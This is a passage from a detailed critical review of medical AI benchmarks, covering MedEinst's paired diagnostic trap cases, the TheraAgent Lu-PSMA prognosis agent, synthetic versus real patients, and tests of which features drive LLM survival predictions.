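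One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man with sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In both cases, he smokes and a relative has had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the control case, he has had a spontaneous pneumothorax himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). The model in the example answered "pneumothorax" both times.

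The paper's labels are confusing at this point. Its formulas use "ground truth" for the original diagnosis, which is wrong for the trap case, and "bias" for the new diagnosis, which is right. Its worked example and its prompts do the opposite and call the embolism the truth. The scoring is clearer with neutral letters, where A is the original diagnosis and B is the new one:

baseline accuracy = pairs with A on the control / all pairs

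robust accuracy = pairs with A on the control and B on the trap / all pairs

bias trap rate = pairs with A on both / pairs with A on the control

The bias trap rate counts only pairs in which the model got the control case right, because if the model can't diagnose the ordinary case, an error on the edited case isn't evidence that the edit misled it.

Four board-certified physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs against seven yes/no criteria, such as whether both cases were plausible and whether the edit was minimal. The paper gives a pass rate of 96.1%, with substantial agreement between the physicians (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). Under the stated rule, a pair had to meet all seven criteria to pass, so the pass rate can't be higher than 94.3%, the share of pairs that met the criterion that pairs failed most often. The two figures may count different things, but either way the physicians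 accepted the great majority of the pairs.

A more serious weakness is that the model judges only had to find the new diagnosis "plausible and likely", not more likely than the original. A young smoker with a family history of pneumothorax could still have a collapsed lung even if he once had a clot, and a doctor would order a scan. Some of the recorded errors may therefore be reasonable answers to uncertain cases.

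### What the MedEinst results show

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested ten general models, five medical models, two multi-agent systems and an agent of their own. The table shows selected results in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Like the bias trap rate, they cover only the pairs whose control case the system solved.

| System | Control right | Both right | Bias trap rate | Trap right | Some other diagnosis on trap |
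|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 46.1 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9 | 3.2 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
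| MDAgents, using Qwen3-32B | 29.7 | 10.3 | 40.3 | 34.8 | 24.8 |
| ECR-Agent, using Qwen3-32B | 69.5 | 24.2 | 33.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |

Every model did badly on the edited cases. GPT-5 solved just over half of the controls, and in half of the pairs where it solved the control, it repeated the original diagnosis even though the decisive fact had changed.

A model can have a low bias trap rate and still get many trap cases wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was nine points below GPT-5's, but the two models were right on the trap cases equally often, and Claude more often gave a third diagnosis. The rate is also calculated from a different set of pairs for each model. Lingshu-7B has one of the lowest rates in the table, but it solved only 15% of the controls, and those were probably the easier ones.

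Chen, Zhu and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that stronger models are more prone to the effect because they have learned the usual patterns more thoroughly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have both high baseline accuracy and high trap rates, but the researchers also found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness. Within the Qwen3 family, the trap rate was 54% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 43% for both the 32-billion and 235-billion models.

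The team also had GPT-5 sort its own errors by how it used the decisive fact in its written reasoning, and human experts who checked a subset largely agreed with the sorting. In about 35% of the errors, the fact never appeared in the reasoning, which the team calls blindness. In 43%, the fact appeared but GPT-5 made too little use of it (underthinking), and in 22%, GPT-5 explained it away to keep the original diagnosis (overthinking). The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the errors in which GPT-5 acknowledged the fact, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they are more likely shares of all its errors. Written reasoning is not a complete record of what influenced an answer, so "blindness" may include cases in which the fact had some effect.

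### An agent that checks the evidence

ECR-Agent, the team's proposed remedy, makes a model look for evidence that would separate the candidate diagnoses. It first produces five candidates by ordinary reasoning and, separately, a neutral list of the patient's findings. It then searches medical databases for findings that distinguish the candidates, and works out what each disease should have produced in this patient. Each candidate d receives a score:

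S(d) = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × expected findings that are missing

The researchers set the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. A language model makes the final choice using these scores, its initial assessment and similar cases that the agent solved earlier. The agent collected those solved cases by working through 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting it for up to three rounds per case.

ECR-Agent reached a robust accuracy of 24.2%, about double the 11.9% of plain Qwen3-32B. Much of this gain came from better overall diagnosis. Among pairs whose control case was diagnosed correctly, the share whose trap case was also diagnosed correctly rose only from 29.5% to 34.8%. Had that share stayed at 29.5%, the extra correct controls would still have raised robust accuracy to about 20.5%. ECR-Agent had also practiced on cases from the same dataset as the test, and the other systems had no such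 practice.

A version without the practice stage solved 55.5% of the controls, and in the pairs where it solved the control, it was right on 35.9% of the traps. The evidence checks therefore seem to account for the modest improvement on traps, and practice mainly helped with the ordinary cases. MDAgents, in which several runs of the model play different roles and discuss the case, solved far fewer controls but reached almost the same share on traps (34.8%).

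The agent's reasoning in the chest-pain case is also weaker than its correct answer suggests. It treated the earlier clot as ruling out a pneumothorax, but a clot only makes an embolism more likely. It also judged pneumothorax less likely because the account mentioned no scan, though confirming an embolism requires a scan too.

### Newer models and a looser trap rate

Newer models have done better on a similar test. For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), a three-member medical team wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy and children's illnesses. GPT-5.4 got 77.4% of the unedited cases right, and got both cases right in 57.6% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.0% and 60.8%. Both models had bias trap rates of about 26%. *MamaReason* (2026) reports a bias trap rate of 23.3% on the same pairs for a clinical model trained with reinforcement learning. That model got both cases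 right in 138 of the 217 pairs.

These rates aren't comparable with MedEinst's, because Adewuyi and colleagues count any wrong answer on the edited case as falling into the trap. By that definition, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71%, not 52%. The looser definition is also a poor measure of fixation on the first diagnosis. Adewuyi and colleagues give the full counts for one setup of GPT-4o. It solved the unedited case in 167 pairs and missed the edited one in 60 of those (35.9%). Across all 217 pairs, it missed the edited case in 78 (also 35.9%). Solving the unedited case made no difference to the risk of missing the edited one, so the "trap rate" was just the error rate on edited cases. The error rate on unedited cases was 23%, so the edited cases were clearly harder for the model, but these counts can't show whether it was repeating its diagnosis from the unedited case.

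### From diagnosis to prognosis

MedEinst tests diagnosis, where the disease is already present and a single fact can sometimes determine the correct answer. In prognosis, the outcome has not happened yet, and patients with the same record can have different outcomes. Editing a patient summary therefore changes how likely an outcome is, but does not determine whether it happens.

For example, changing "high PSMA uptake" to "lower PSMA uptake" in a TheraP summary should reduce the chance of a PSA response from roughly 91% to 52%. The best yes/no answer is "yes" for both versions, so a test that expected the answer to flip would penalise a good forecaster, while one that accepted "yes" twice would fail to catch a forecaster who ignored uptake. Tests using prognostic pairs should therefore require a probability and check whether it moves in the right direction by about the right amount.

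Finding the right amount is difficult because trials usually report the effect of one factor at a time, and the factors overlap. Edits can also produce combinations of findings that are rare in real patients. If a researcher changes three bone metastases to thirty but leaves the alkaline phosphatase normal, a strange answer from the model may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary patients.

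Researchers can also generate synthetic patients and sort them by difficulty. They can produce hundreds of cases with any mixture of signs, including combinations that a single hospital might see once a year. If a model is less accurate on conflicting cases than on straightforward ones, it handles conflict badly, at least as the researchers have defined it. But the answer key comes from the same rules or probabilities that produced the patients, so a high score shows that the model agrees with those rules, not that it would succeed with real people. If a program draws each outcome at random, sorting the cases by outcome also brings back the problem of the 30 responders. Chen and colleagues sorted TheraAgent's synthetic patients into clear, ambiguous and misleading cases. They define misleading cases by a conflict between surface features and true prognostic factors, not by a surprising outcome,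 but they don't explain how they applied that definition to individual patients.

### Real patients with the cue held constant

Real patients have real outcomes, but researchers can't change a cue in them. They can instead split the patients into strata, groups in which everyone has the same value of the cue. If a model can still rank patients by risk when all of them have many metastases, it must be using something besides the number of metastases.

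Muhammad Dawood and colleagues used this approach in a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* of AI systems that predict molecular markers, such as gene mutations, from microscope images of tumours. Doctors normally find these markers with laboratory tests. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

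In colorectal cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A system can therefore score well at predicting BRAF mutations by detecting MSI instead. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that confusing the two would lead to the wrong treatment. The researchers checked for such shortcuts by testing the systems within groups such as patients with MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers, whose tissue looks very abnormal. Accuracy "fell substantially" within these groups, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*.

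A fall within groups isn't enough to prove that a model relies on a shortcut. Even a perfect forecaster loses some discrimination when everyone in the group shares a useful fact. The 200 invented patients show how much:

| Forecaster | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, many metastases | AUROC, few metastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the metastasis count | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uses both facts correctly | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

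Both forecasters score lower within the groups, but the one who relies on the cue falls to chance, while the one who uses both facts stays well above it. The score within each group is therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

Comparing a model with a simple rule also helps. In Dawood and colleagues' study, the AI systems scored just over 80% on accuracy for some of the markers, while tumour grade alone scored around 75%. Pathologists already record grade, so the image analysis added only about five points for those markers. This is good evidence that high overall accuracy can come largely from a familiar feature. But the study tested image models on existing characteristics of the tumour, so it doesn't show how often language models make the same mistake when predicting survival.

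Stratification also needs many patients. A test within TheraP's 20 patients with metastases in internal organs, for example, would be mostly noise. It controls only for the cues that researchers think to hold constant, so a model that scores well among patients with many metastases may still be following some other shortcut.

### Traps in both directions

A good set of misleading cases includes some patients whose prospects are better than they appear and others whose prospects are worse. Of the difficult patients discussed earlier, the man with many bone metastases and high PSMA uptake has a better chance of a PSA response than he appears to, while the man with three metastases, one of them in the liver, has worse prospects than he appears to.

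The next table shows how four forecasters score on an invented set of 100 misleading cases, half in each direction. The correct answer in each case is the outcome the full evidence favours.

| Forecaster | Right when the patient looks bad (50 cases) | Right when the patient looks good (50 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the surface cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts a good outcome | 50 | 0 | 50 |
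| Always predicts a bad outcome | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Weighs all the evidence, with some mistakes | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If the set contained only patients who look likely to do badly but do well, a forecaster who always predicts a good outcome would get a perfect score and beat one who weighs the evidence. A forecaster who follows the surface cue and one who always predicts a bad outcome would both score zero, so the test couldn't distinguish reliance on the cue from a general tendency to predict bad outcomes. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) makes the same point using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two classes apart from a general tendency to favor one answer. That tendency alone can produce high accuracy when the test contains only one class.

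One-sided test sets are especially risky for judging remedies. If a set contains only patients who look worse than they are, any change that makes a model predict good outcomes more often, such as adding a few encouraging sentences to the prompt, would raise its score. Researchers could mistake this for better use of the evidence. A set that also included patients who look well but have poor prospects would reveal the problem, because the model would get more of those patients wrong. Researchers need to report the scores for the two groups separately, since a model could score 50% overall by always predicting a good outcome, always predicting a poor one, or guessing at random.

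## The TheraAgent experiment

Chen and colleagues built TheraAgent to predict how patients will do on Lu-PSMA therapy and described it in a March 2026 preprint. It is unrelated to the treatment-planning system of the same name by Li, Lai and colleagues (2026). On 80 misleading synthetic cases, TheraAgent was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4o alone. Chen and colleagues credit this gain to trial evidence, but no test isolates the effect of that evidence on those cases. In real patients, removing it led to only two fewer correct answers out of 70.

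### How the system reaches a prediction

GPT-4o does the work at every stage, under different instructions. Three agents begin by extracting facts from separate parts of the record:

- The "Radiologist" reads the PSMA scan report and notes the level of PSMA uptake (high, moderate, low or heterogeneous), the sites of metastasis and a rough description of the amount of tumour.
- The "Biochemist" collects PSA and its trend, haemoglobin, alkaline phosphatase, lactate dehydrogenase and kidney function.
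- The "Oncologist" looks through the clinical notes, in several languages if necessary, for earlier treatments, ECOG grade and other illnesses.

Each agent fills in a structured form and gives its extraction a confidence score from 0 to 1. A fourth agent, the Integrator, merges the forms into one profile. Chen and colleagues prompt it to give more weight to extractions with higher scores and to resolve conflicts by checking the underlying evidence. They call this "confidence-weighted consensus" but give no formula, so the weighting depends on how GPT-4o interprets the instruction. The agents also read different documents and mostly fill in different fields, so their extractions may seldom conflict.

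The profile then goes to a memory of past patients, which stores each patient's profile with the known outcome. The system finds the k most similar patients and calculates the share who had a good outcome:

case rate = similar patients with the outcome / k

If four of the five most similar patients had a PSA response, the case rate is 80%. The memory also computes a response rate for any combination of features that at least three patients share. For a group of three, that rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The paper gives the example of eight patients with high PSMA uptake and no liver metastases, seven of whom responded. It reports their response rate as 77.8%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%, and 77.8% is seven out of nine.

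At the same time, the system searches its knowledge base of 23 publications on Lu-PSMA therapy. Nuclear medicine physicians guided the selection, which centres on the VISION and TheraP trials and also includes reviews and outcome studies. From these publications the team extracted 11 prognostic factors, such as high PSMA uptake (better PSA response) and liver metastases (shorter survival). The system turns the patient's profile into queries such as "liver metastasis prognosis" and retrieves matching passages. Some of the trial figures in the paper's examples are wrong.

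A final prompt gives GPT-4o the profile, the similar patients and the trial passages, and asks for yes/no predictions that cite them. The team calls this step "evidence-calibrated reasoning", but it isn't calibration in the statistical sense, because no rule specifies how to combine an 80% case rate with, say, a 66% response rate from a trial. The paper reports only accuracy and F1, which combines the share of true "yes" cases a system finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. Without probabilities, readers can't check whether the system is right more often when it is more certain.

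### The real and synthetic patients

The 35 real patients had all received multiple cycles of Lu-PSMA therapy at one hospital, unnamed in the preprint. PSA fell by at least half in 18 of them, and 22 lived for more than 12 months.

Requiring multiple cycles may have made the group healthier than the patients a doctor sees before treatment. Some patients die or get worse after one cycle, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. In *Prompt PSA changes as a prognostic marker for response to PSMA-radioligand therapy*, Bosbach, Alsheikh and colleagues (2026) followed 76 patients treated in Bern. Ten had only one cycle, and 15 stopped before the end of week 12 because their cancer had progressed. The two papers share three authors, but neither reports whether their patients overlap.

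Since 35 patients are too few to sort by difficulty, Chen and colleagues created 400 synthetic ones. They sampled patient profiles from published VISION and TheraP statistics, including PSA levels, metastasis rates and the probability of each outcome. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then wrote the clinical documents from templates. The last step was a consistency check that the paper calls "multi-expert verification". The paper also uses "expert" for its GPT-4o agents, so it is unclear whether doctors took part.

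The synthetic set contains 200 clear, 120 ambiguous and 80 misleading cases. Of the 400 patients, 168 (42%) had a PSA response and 224 (56%) survived past 12 months. The response rate is close to VISION's and far below TheraP's.

### Accuracy on real patients

Chen and colleagues compared TheraAgent with seven other ways of using GPT-4o. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and self-consistency takes the most common answer from several such runs. The RAG version searches the same 23 publications as TheraAgent. MedAgents, MDAgents and MedAgent-Pro are general medical systems that use several agents and have no special material on Lu-PSMA therapy.

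The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The last row shows how a rule that predicts a good outcome for everyone would score.

| Method | PSA response (of 35) | Survival (of 35) | Together (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 17 | 34 (48.6%) |
| With chain-of-thought | 20 | 17 | 37 (52.9%) |
| With self-consistency | 14 | 19 | 33 (47.1%) |
| With RAG | 23 | 23 | 46 (65.7%) |
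| MedAgents | 17 | 21 | 38 (54.3%) |
| MDAgents | 21 | 23 | 44 (62.9%) |
| MedAgent-Pro | 19 | 21 | 40 (57.1%) |
| TheraAgent | 27 | 26 | 53 (75.7%) |
| Always "yes" | 18 | 22 | 40 (57.1%) |

Four of the seven rival methods did worse than always answering "yes", and MedAgent-Pro only matched it. TheraAgent got 19 more answers right than plain GPT-4o, but only 13 more than always answering "yes" would have. The comparison with GPT-4o therefore makes TheraAgent look better than it should, especially as the F1 scores imply that GPT-4o predicted bad outcomes far more often than they occurred.

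The sample is also very small, at 35 patients. TheraAgent correctly predicted PSA response for 27 of them (77.1%, 95% confidence interval 61.0% to 87.9%) and survival for 26 (74.3%, 95% confidence interval 57.9% to 85.8%). Always predicting survival would be right for 62.9% of these patients, which is within the survival interval, so TheraAgent may have no real advantage over that rule in predicting survival, though its PSA result is harder to explain that way.

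TheraAgent's lead over RAG is four patients for PSA response and three for survival. A fair test of this lead uses only the patients for whom exactly one of the two systems was right, and the paper doesn't include that number. In the case most favourable to TheraAgent, it was right for every patient RAG got right, plus four more for PSA response. Even then, if the systems were equally good, a four-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. For survival, a three-to-nothing split would occur one time in four. Treating the two results as independent would overstate the evidence for a lead, because both come from the same 35 patients.

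Chance may also affect the individual scores. Chen and colleagues report one score per method, with no repeated runs. Self-consistency should make chain-of-thought answers steadier, yet it got six fewer PSA predictions right than chain-of-thought alone. This gap between two closely related methods is larger than TheraAgent's lead over RAG on either question.

TheraAgent's reported lead over MDAgents and MedAgent-Pro is more than 20% in the abstract but "over 13%" in the results section. TheraAgent got 53 of 70 answers right and MDAgents got 44, a difference of 12.9 percentage points. This is a relative improvement of about 20%, which may be the figure used in the abstract.

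The experiment also lacks a comparison with a conventional prediction tool, which is a more serious omission. *The role of multimodality imaging in selection, response assessment, and follow-up*, a review, describes a model by Moazemi and colleagues that combines measurements from the PSMA scan with alkaline phosphatase and two other clinical facts. The model identified 75% of responders and 75% of non-responders, so its accuracy was also 75%, though in different patients. The review warns that such scan measurements can vary with the equipment and produce spurious patterns.

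The nomograms for Lu-PSMA therapy would have been another obvious comparison. Herrmann and colleagues' nomogram for PSA response had an AUROC of 0.72. If the scores of responders and non-responders follow bell curves of equal width and the two groups are the same size, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 66%. TheraAgent's 77.1% is higher, but its interval includes 66%, so these data can't show that its four GPT-4o stages predict response better than the nomogram.

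### Removing one component at a time

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation on the 35 real patients, in which they removed one component of the system and repeated the test.

| Version of TheraAgent | PSA response (of 35) | Survival (of 35) | Together (of 70) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27 | 26 | 53 (75.7%) | – |
| Without the extraction agents | 22 | 24 | 46 (65.7%) | 7 |
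| Without the memory | 24 | 25 | 49 (70.0%) | 4 |
| Without evidence-calibrated reasoning | 25 | 26 | 51 (72.9%) | 2 |

Removing the trial evidence had the smallest effect. It reduced the number of correct PSA predictions by two and did not change survival accuracy. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion about "the necessity of evidence grounding", because the version without the trial evidence still scored higher than every rival method, including RAG.

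The trial evidence looks more useful when it is added to plain GPT-4o, as in the RAG version, where the score rose from 34 to 46 out of 70. That is a gain of 12 correct answers, compared with two when GPT-4o already had structured profiles and past cases. One explanation is that the components overlap. If the memory shows that four of five similar men responded, a passage linking high uptake with response adds little. Another is that the passages made GPT-4o more likely to answer "yes", which could raise the score by itself, because answering "yes" every time would have given six more correct answers than plain GPT-4o.

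The extraction agents appear to matter most, and without them TheraAgent did no better than RAG. They may help by finding facts in messy records. They also determine which details reach the final prompt and how prominent they are, so a worrying sentence in a scan report may become one field among many. But seven answers out of 70 is weak evidence for ranking the components, particularly without repeated runs.

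### Accuracy on clear, ambiguous and misleading cases

The argument that TheraAgent reduces surface-cue errors depends on the synthetic patients, because Chen and colleagues didn't sort the real ones by difficulty. The table shows how many cases each method got right, calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Clear (200) | Ambiguous (120) | Misleading (80) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
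| GPT-4o | 159 (79.5%) | 76 (63.3%) | 32 (40.0%) | 267 (66.8%) |
| GPT-4o with RAG | 179 (89.5%) | 84 (70.0%) | 44 (55.0%) | 307 (76.8%) |
| MDAgents | 172 (86.0%) | 80 (66.7%) | 41 (51.3%) | 293 (73.3%) |
| MedAgent-Pro | 166 (83.0%) | 82 (68.3%) | 38 (47.5%) | 286 (71.5%) |
| TheraAgent | 190 (95.0%) | 95 (79.2%) | 63 (78.8%) | 348 (87.0%) |

The paper doesn't specify whether these figures refer to PSA response, survival or both. Every percentage for a difficulty level corresponds to a whole number of patients, which suggests that each patient was scored once. That score could be for one of the two questions, or for getting both right.

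The gap between TheraAgent and RAG on the misleading cases is unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals (69% to 86% and 44% to 65%) don't overlap. RAG, which uses the same knowledge base, accounts for 12 of the 31 additional patients that TheraAgent got right, or 15 of the 38.8 percentage points. The other 19 must be due to something else in the system, such as the extraction agents, the memory or the way the final prompt combines the evidence.

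Retrieval reduced GPT-4o's errors by nearly half on the clear cases (from 41 to 21), but by only a quarter on the cases with misleading cues (from 48 to 36). The rest of TheraAgent's design cut the remaining errors by about half in both groups (from 21 to 10 and from 36 to 17).

An ablation on the misleading cases would show which component was responsible, but the paper reports none. The results for real patients are a poor substitute because real records are messy, so careful extraction may matter more for them than for the synthetic patients' documents, which were written from templates and should be easier to read. If so, more of the gain on synthetic patients could come from the memory, whose contents the paper doesn't describe.

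### The man with bright bone metastases

Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with one patient, G1_06. They do not say whether he is real or synthetic. He is 68, with an ECOG grade of 1 and a PSA of 45.2. His cancer has spread only to bone, and he has already had hormone therapy and docetaxel. The brightest point on his PSMA scan has an uptake value of 32.5. His PSA responded to treatment and he lived for more than 12 months.

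GPT-4o predicted the opposite on both questions, explaining, "Bone metastases indicate advanced disease." MedAgents made the same predictions. One of its agents cited the number of bone metastases, another wrote "Prior chemo failure is negative", and they then agreed on a poor prognosis. The discussion didn't help because both agents raised unfavourable facts and neither mentioned the bright scan.

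TheraAgent's output lists high PSMA uptake as a sign of better response and the absence of liver metastases as a sign of longer survival. The output also cites a PSA response in four of five similar patients, and the answer to both questions is "yes".

The facts that GPT-4o and MedAgents cited have prognostic value. *PSMA-targeted radioligand therapy in advanced prostate cancer*, a narrative review, lists extensive bone involvement, a higher number of lesions and earlier taxane chemotherapy among the factors independently associated with shorter survival on this treatment. It describes chemotherapy history as a marker of advanced, resistant disease, not as harmful in itself. GPT-4o and MedAgents were wrong to treat these details as decisive. In VISION, most patients on the drug lived past 12 months despite earlier taxanes and, usually, bone metastases. Based on that alone, a forecaster would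 predict that this man would live past 12 months too.

High uptake is also a good reason to expect a PSA response, though its strength is somewhat uncertain because TheraP divided its patients by average uptake and the published summary gives only the peak. More than half of the men on each side of the trial's cut-off responded, so "yes" is the better answer whichever side a patient falls on.

The example is limited evidence because the trial passages, the similar patients and the structured profile all support the same answer, so we can't tell which of them changed the prediction. A written citation doesn't prove that the cited passage did, because a model can cite a passage that had little influence on its answer. Chen and colleagues also don't show any patient whose outcome TheraAgent predicted incorrectly, although it made 17 errors in 70 predictions on the real patients.

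### Synthetic patients from the same trials

VISION and TheraP supplied the statistics for the synthetic patients and are also central to the knowledge base. TheraAgent and RAG could therefore look up some of the relationships that shaped the test. For example, if the generator tends to give good outcomes to patients with high uptake and no liver metastases, a system that retrieves this rule from its knowledge base will score well on the synthetic patients, even if the rule is much weaker in an ordinary hospital.

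The synthetic outcomes appear unusually easy to predict. TheraAgent reached 87.0% overall and 95.0% on clear cases, far above the roughly 66% that corresponds to the nomogram's performance in VISION. It also did almost exactly as well on misleading cases as on ambiguous ones, as one would expect if a system could get most of the misleading cases right by using a short list of factors.

Chen and colleagues could reply that controlled tests need a known source of truth. *ClinDEF* (2025), a framework for testing diagnostic reasoning, generates its cases from a medical knowledge graph and an encyclopedia for this reason. The cases are consistent, have few missing details and are new to the model, though the paper calls real cases the gold standard. Chen and colleagues could add that GPT-4o read documents written by another company's model, so it wasn't being tested on its own prose.

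The best reply to the circularity objection is that RAG had the same knowledge base, so access to the trials can't by itself explain why TheraAgent beat RAG by 19 misleading cases. This defends the system but not the claim about trial evidence, because the 15-point gain from retrieval is the part of the result most vulnerable to this circularity.

Tests on real patients avoid the problem of circular test construction, and Chen and colleagues deserve credit for including some. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) presents 13 applications of synthetic medical text, almost all of them tested only on more synthetic text, and identifies transfer to real communication as the central open question. RAG's 12 additional correct answers on the real patients can't be due to circularity, but they don't show that RAG helped with misleading cases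 in particular. If a fifth of the real cases were misleading, as in the synthetic set, there would be only seven.

### No published rule for "misleading"

Exactly 50% of the cases are clear, 30% are ambiguous and 20% are misleading, so the team probably generated cases to fill quotas. The paper gives no rule for assigning a case to a group. If the "true prognostic factors" in a misleading case are the same 11 factors that the team extracted for the knowledge base, then "misleading" partly means "a case that the knowledge base gets right". If the team used outcomes to choose the misleading cases, those cases could be hard because of chance as much as conflicting evidence. According to the results section, TheraAgent "correctly identifies favorable prognosis" in these cases, which hints that most of them may look unfavorable but have a favorable prognosis.

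The labels do seem to capture something about difficulty, since accuracy falls from clear to ambiguous to misleading cases for all five systems. GPT-4o's below-chance score on the misleading cases also fits the idea that the cues make it more likely to choose the wrong answer. Publishing the generation rules and a few dozen cases would let doctors judge whether a careful colleague would have reached the intended answer from the record alone.

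### Past cases and test cases

TheraAgent's memory contains patients with known outcomes, but the paper doesn't state which patients were in it during each test. The paper describes the dataset as having only 35 documented cases, so the real patients may have been used both in the memory and as test cases. This can be done properly by predicting each patient's outcome using the other 34, or by adding patients to the memory one by one after predicting their outcomes.

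If a patient's own record was in the memory, however, the system could retrieve his outcome. Suppose it looks up five similar cases: the patient himself and four others, split evenly between responders and non-responders. The response rate among the five is three out of five if he responded and two out of five if he didn't. The majority therefore matches his outcome in both cases, even though the other four patients provide no information about it.

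*MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical language models, does report this kind of separation. The team generated new training cases only from a training portion of their case collection, which they kept separate from the test cases and checked for overlap with them.

In the ablation, TheraAgent got 49 of 70 answers right on the real patients without any memory, so a leak could explain about four of the full system's correct answers but not its whole lead over GPT-4o. There is no such limit for the synthetic patients. If the memory held other synthetic patients, the system could have learned patterns in the generator's output from them, even if no patient appeared twice. The RAG version had no past cases, so a fairer comparison would give GPT-4o the trial passages and the same five similar patients in one prompt.

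### An older model and no public code

Every method in the comparison used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was already being retired when the preprint appeared. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Microsoft retired its standard deployments of the May and August 2024 versions on 31 March. Chen and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

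Using one model throughout makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't show how often a current model would make these mistakes. A model that already knows the VISION and TheraP results and weighs them sensibly might gain little from retrieval or extra agents. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than the forecaster, wrote the synthetic records, but the paper doesn't report how well it would have forecast outcomes.

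The preprint promises code "upon acceptance", but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public code, independent replication or test of the method on a 2026 model. Kuangyu Shi, the preprint's last-named author, has since worked on a different approach. *Asking the Scan a Question* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine*, with Mohamed Kassar as first author and Shi as senior author, in which a model receives scans, clinical data and a question about survival. Because that system uses images as well as text, its results can't confirm or refute TheraAgent's. Rerunning the 400 synthetic cases on a current model, with and without the trial passages, would be a much more direct check and would require only the cases and prompts.

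## Which details drive the predictions

A model relies on a detail in a patient summary if changing that detail, and nothing else, would change its prediction. This is a mistake only if the detail moves the prediction further than it should. Chen and colleagues did not measure how far GPT-4o's prediction for patient G1_06 moves when the bone metastases in the summary change, or how far a good forecast would move, so they could not show that the model gave the metastases too much weight.

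Researchers have four main ways to test for reliance on a detail.

| Test | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing groups of features | Give the model only the stage of the cancer | How well the model can predict from those facts | How it weighs them when it has the full record |
| Editing one fact | Change "three metastases" to "thirty" and ask again | That the fact affects the answer for this patient | Whether the effect is the right size |
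| Scoring each piece of evidence | Try many combinations of facts and record how strongly the model favours each answer | Which facts matter, alone or together | Whether a strong effect is a mistake |
| Reading the stated reasons | Have doctors review the explanation | Whether the argument is medically sound | Whether the argument produced the answer |

### Removing groups of features

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran a large test of the first kind with Survprompt, their method for getting survival estimates from language models. They used data on patients with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer, about 25,000 from the public MSK-CHORD dataset and about 91,000 from a private dataset from Providence, a network of 51 hospitals in seven US states. A program turned each patient's table of facts into a short paragraph, and the language model estimated survival over the next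 ten years from that paragraph, without being trained on these patients.

The team tried nine OpenAI models and used GPT-5.6-Sol, from July 2026, for the main results. For comparison, they trained a random survival forest for each cancer in each dataset, using 80% of the patients, and tested both methods on the other 20%. The table shows the average error in years for four of the ten groups.

| Patients | GPT-5.6-Sol | Random survival forest |
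|---|---|---|
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| Colorectal, Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 |

GPT-5.6-Sol's error was close to that of the forests in several groups and lower for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD. But about two thirds of those prostate patients had no recorded death, so the researchers estimated their survival times from the training data. The prompt also covered only ten years, so if a patient's death was estimated at year 15, the model's prediction was off by at least five years.

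The forests were better at ranking patients for every cancer in both datasets. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6-Sol had the lower error, but its C-index was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the forest. A model can have a lower error and still rank patients worse, because predicting a typical survival time for everyone may give a tolerable average error but doesn't distinguish between patients.

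To find out which features mattered, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues repeated the test on lung cancer patients using one group of features at a time. In MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6-Sol's error was 2.35 years with all the features and 2.39 years with only the disease-state features, which describe the stage and whether the cancer had progressed. With only treatment history, the error was 3.00 years. The next table shows the C-index for each group.

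| Features given | GPT-5.6-Sol, MSK-CHORD | Forest, MSK-CHORD | GPT-5.6-Sol, Providence | Forest, Providence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
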